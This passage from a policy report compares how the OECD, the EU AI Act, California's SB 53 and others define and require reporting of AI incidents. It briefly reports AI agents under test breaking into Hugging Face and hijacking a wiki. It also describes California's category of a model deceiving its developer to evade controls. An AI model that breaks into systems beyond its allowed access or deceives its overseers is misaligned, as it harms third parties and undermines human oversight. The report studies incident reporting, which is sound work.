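News coverage also misses some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 cases involving children from AIM, the AIID and a third collection, AIAAIC. It warns that all three depend mainly on English-language sources, and that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. AIM's 17 entries for 1 December came from at least seven countries, including Egypt and Bangladesh, but seven were from the United States. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026)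 adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Companies can also know of many more events than the press does. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. AIM had collected fewer than 20,000 entries on all subjects since it began, so most of those incidents cannot have had their own entry. Many of them may have harmed nobody, though, so not all would be AI incidents in the OECD's sense.

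The OECD has always acknowledged that news reports cover only part of the problem, and it has recently described AIM more precisely. In February 2026 it called AIM a "monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources", and by November it was calling it a "media discourse monitor". The new description fits the numbers better, because they can show which harms journalists are writing about and when a new type of case first attracts attention.

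AIM is also useful for finding individual cases, provided the reader checks the original articles. For example, in the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026), Catherine Régis and two co-authors cited an AIM entry for recent cases involving AI agents.

### Public submissions have not opened

Reports from the public could fill some of the gaps. The OECD plans a submission process based on the common reporting framework. A September 2025 copy of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described this process as "currently being developed", and the wording was the same on 2 December 2026. The OECD also wants to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

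For now, AIM uses fields from the framework, but a language model fills them in from press coverage. This can show whether the categories suit news stories, but not whether members of the public would understand the questions.

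## How far have governments and international bodies adopted the OECD's work?

Perset and colleagues call the common reporting framework a "global benchmark" that countries can adapt to their own laws. A government can copy the OECD's wording, cite the OECD while keeping its own terms, or write a separate definition. GPAI's approval of the framework is the clearest case of an international body accepting the text unchanged, but GPAI had already combined its AI work with the OECD's, so it was not really an outside body. The European Commission cites the OECD in draft guidance. The EU, California and New York have written their own definitions into law.

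### The EU definition came first

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" closely resembles the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" because the OECD took its wording from the EU. Perset and Aranda say their definition "aligns with" the one in the proposed Act, and they print the EU clause in an annex. They used the version the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, one day before the OECD's committee approved their paper. Three Commission officials, including the group's co-chair, Irina Orssich, also gave feedback on the paper.

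| Element | EU "serious incident" | OECD "serious AI incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems, including through a series of events |
| Health | A death, or serious harm to a person's health | The same, and serious harm to the health of groups |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of management or operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of management and operation |
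| Rights | A breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | A serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

The OECD's mention of labour and intellectual property rights probably matters less in Europe than elsewhere, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both. The OECD's mention of communities makes more of a difference. If AI-generated rumours divided a town without damaging property or breaching anyone's rights, the OECD's definition could cover that harm, but the EU's could not.

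The EU text is broader on rights because it doesn't require the breach to be serious. The July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't change the definition, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What the Commission took from the OECD

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers are mainly the companies that develop the systems, and high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. In September 2025 the Commission published a reporting form and draft guidance on this duty.

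The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names AIM and the common reporting framework, and says the EU seeks to align its approach with the OECD's "wherever possible". The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened the public consultation, repeats this aim. The draft calls the two OECD products "reporting regimes", although no one is required to report to either. A footnote in the draft quotes the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and a serious AI incident in full.

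The OECD's documented influence on the European Commission is limited to use as a reference. The Commission cites the OECD's definitions in a survey of how other frameworks use the word "incident", which the EU AI Act leaves undefined. It then describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. This is much narrower than the OECD's meaning, which includes harm from systems that work as intended.

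The draft is most useful where the OECD left gaps, as with "indirectly" and "serious". The European Commission considers an incident or malfunction to have caused harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. One example is a wrong analysis of a medical scan that leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment.

This test alone would not exclude the navigation app that sends a driver into the path of a drunk driver, because the crash would not have happened on another street. But the Commission is looking for an incident or malfunction that led to the harm, not mere use, and the app worked properly.

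The Commission also gives "serious" some content:

- Harm to health is serious if it is life-threatening, puts someone in hospital or impairs a body function, even temporarily.
- Damage to property has to exceed 5% of the purchase price. The main question is whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose.
- A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it contaminates water or destroys records that nobody can reconstruct.
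- A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale".

The last rule adds the severity test that the Act's text lacks. This brings the EU closer to the OECD, though the EU's test is stricter in one respect, since the OECD does not require scale. If a faulty system led to one person's wrongful imprisonment, that could be a serious AI incident under the OECD's definition but might not meet the Commission's test for rights. The draft isn't entirely consistent on this point, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a single loan that a bank refused because of a wrong credit score.

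These rules would apply to the hypothetical waterworks if its dosing system counts as high-risk. The provider would usually have 15 days to report, and could send an incomplete report first if it didn't yet know enough. If an engineer canceled a lethal dose, the OECD would class the event as a serious AI hazard, but the provider would have nothing to report. The forty people with stomach cramps are a borderline case, because cramps might count as a temporary impairment. If one of them died, the provider would have ten days to report. If the whole town's water were contaminated, it would probably have only two days, the limit for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

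The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The Commission wants to use the reports both for early warning and to hold providers accountable, a combination that is rare in other industries.

### When the EU duty starts

The Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has made that date less clear. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

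The Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the new timetable sets no separate date for it. Provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

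Article 73 already applies if read literally, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in effect. So a provider could argue, probably successfully, that it has nothing to report before December 2027.

When the high-risk rules start, they will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore go on using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the tool's provider having to report an incident.

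The guidance is also unfinished. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed it among the texts that the Commission would develop during 2026. By late July the Commission had adopted final guidelines on transparency and published draft ones on classifying high-risk systems, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published final incident guidance by early December, so the references to the OECD could still change or disappear.

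### A separate duty for the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission has also published a form for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

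In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which exposed two gaps in this duty. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The duties under Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, so they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible for the hijacking was a research model it had never released. The OECD's definition also covers such models because it includes the "development" of AI systems as well as their use.

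The other gap is behaviour that does no measurable harm. In the German wiki case, nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so TNW could not find a deadline that clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The OECD could record such an event as an AI hazard, but the EU has no equivalent reporting category.

### American states, China and India

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with SB 53, a law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. The law uses the term "critical safety incident", which The Future Society summarises as a single episode in which a model causes or enables severe harm. Examples include a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

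Developers must report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the statute's categories require actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

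California's definition is far narrower than the OECD's. A chatbot that defames someone, a biased hiring tool and a fatal crash involving an ordinary self-driving car would normally fall outside it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information.

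New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The federal government has put more emphasis on voluntary information sharing. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a trusted intermediary, modelled on those in cybersecurity, that would collect sensitive reports from companies and agencies. The Future Society recommends a version in which the intermediary would remove names before passing the information on.

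India has announced a national AI incident database, which The Future Society presents as a model for other governments. The database would record safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and malicious use. That range is closer to the OECD's than to California's, but the similarity does not show that India took it from the OECD.

| Definition | Actual or potential harm | Misuse | Who reports | Binding |
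|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident and AI hazard | Actual for incidents, potential for hazards | Included | Nobody in particular | No |
| AIID: incident | Actual, alleged or narrowly avoided | Included | Anyone | No |
| EU: serious incident | Actual | For high-risk systems, only if reasonably foreseeable (draft guidance) | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes |
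| California: critical safety incident | Mostly actual | Included, such as help with making weapons | Developers of frontier models | Yes |

### Participation is not adoption

People from several standards bodies took part in the OECD's work, but those bodies' standards do not necessarily use its terms. One of the expert group's co-chairs came from NIST, and others from the European standards organisation CEN-CENELEC, the engineering association IEEE and Standards Australia contributed to the definitions. In 2026 The Future Society was still recommending that national and international standards bodies develop compatible standards for incident reporting, with help from the international network of AI safety institutes.

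The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, could also be confused with the common reporting framework, published the same month. Companies use the Hiroshima framework to describe how they generally manage the risks of advanced AI, not to report incidents, so participation is no evidence that a company has adopted the common framework's 29 fields.

### Three disputes, and how each text answers them

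The OECD and GPAI held an expert workshop on AI incidents with The Future Society in Paris on 14 November 2025. On 4 December, a closed meeting in London discussed the same subject as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. Its participants came from 12 countries and included staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. They identified three disputes, which are a useful test of how far the definitions differ.

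The OECD records both events that cause harm and warning signs of harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only events that cause harm, and California's law covers a warning sign only when it involves a deceptive model. The laws therefore leave out most of what the OECD calls hazards, including near misses.

The European Commission takes a narrower view of misuse than the OECD. It would limit Article 73 to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and would exclude users' unexpected errors. Image generators are not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 73 would not require the provider of one to report the Brad Pitt scam, even if the fraud was foreseeable.

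The third dispute was over slow or scattered effects. California's law concentrates on discrete episodes. The EU definition lacks the OECD's phrase "series of events", but the Commission's draft partly compensates by treating systematic discrimination as reportable, such as when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Ten thousand wrongful refusals of a benefit could therefore count in the EU as well as for the OECD if they breached fundamental rights. Job losses from automation would probably not count under Article 73 unless an employer had also broken the law.

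### One definition or several?

Most participants in London favoured harmonisation. A company may develop a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, and the model may cause harm in a third. If each country defines incidents differently, companies can choose the most lenient rules, and some incidents will not be covered by any country's rules. Shared terms would also let authorities recognise the same fault when it appears in several places.

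Other participants replied that countries differ in risk tolerance, institutional capacity and geopolitical position. Another objection, a legal one, is that the OECD's definition sets no minimum harm, while a company needs to know in advance which events it must report, particularly if it can be fined for not reporting them.

The Future Society recommends a compromise that combines broad definitions with mandatory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It also wants international institutions to publish guidance on using the OECD's framework, and to aim for national systems that can exchange information without identical rules.

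Authorities could add the OECD's labels to the reports they receive and compare the results, without changing their laws. This seems the more realistic course, because existing laws fit the OECD's categories fairly well. Nearly every serious incident under Article 73 would also count as a serious AI incident under the OECD's definitions. An event reported under California's law, in which a model deceived its developer but hurt nobody, would usually count as a serious AI hazard.

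An EU authority could not recover the missing cases by labelling its Article 73 reports, however carefully it did so. The reports would still include few near misses and no harm from systems outside the high-risk list.
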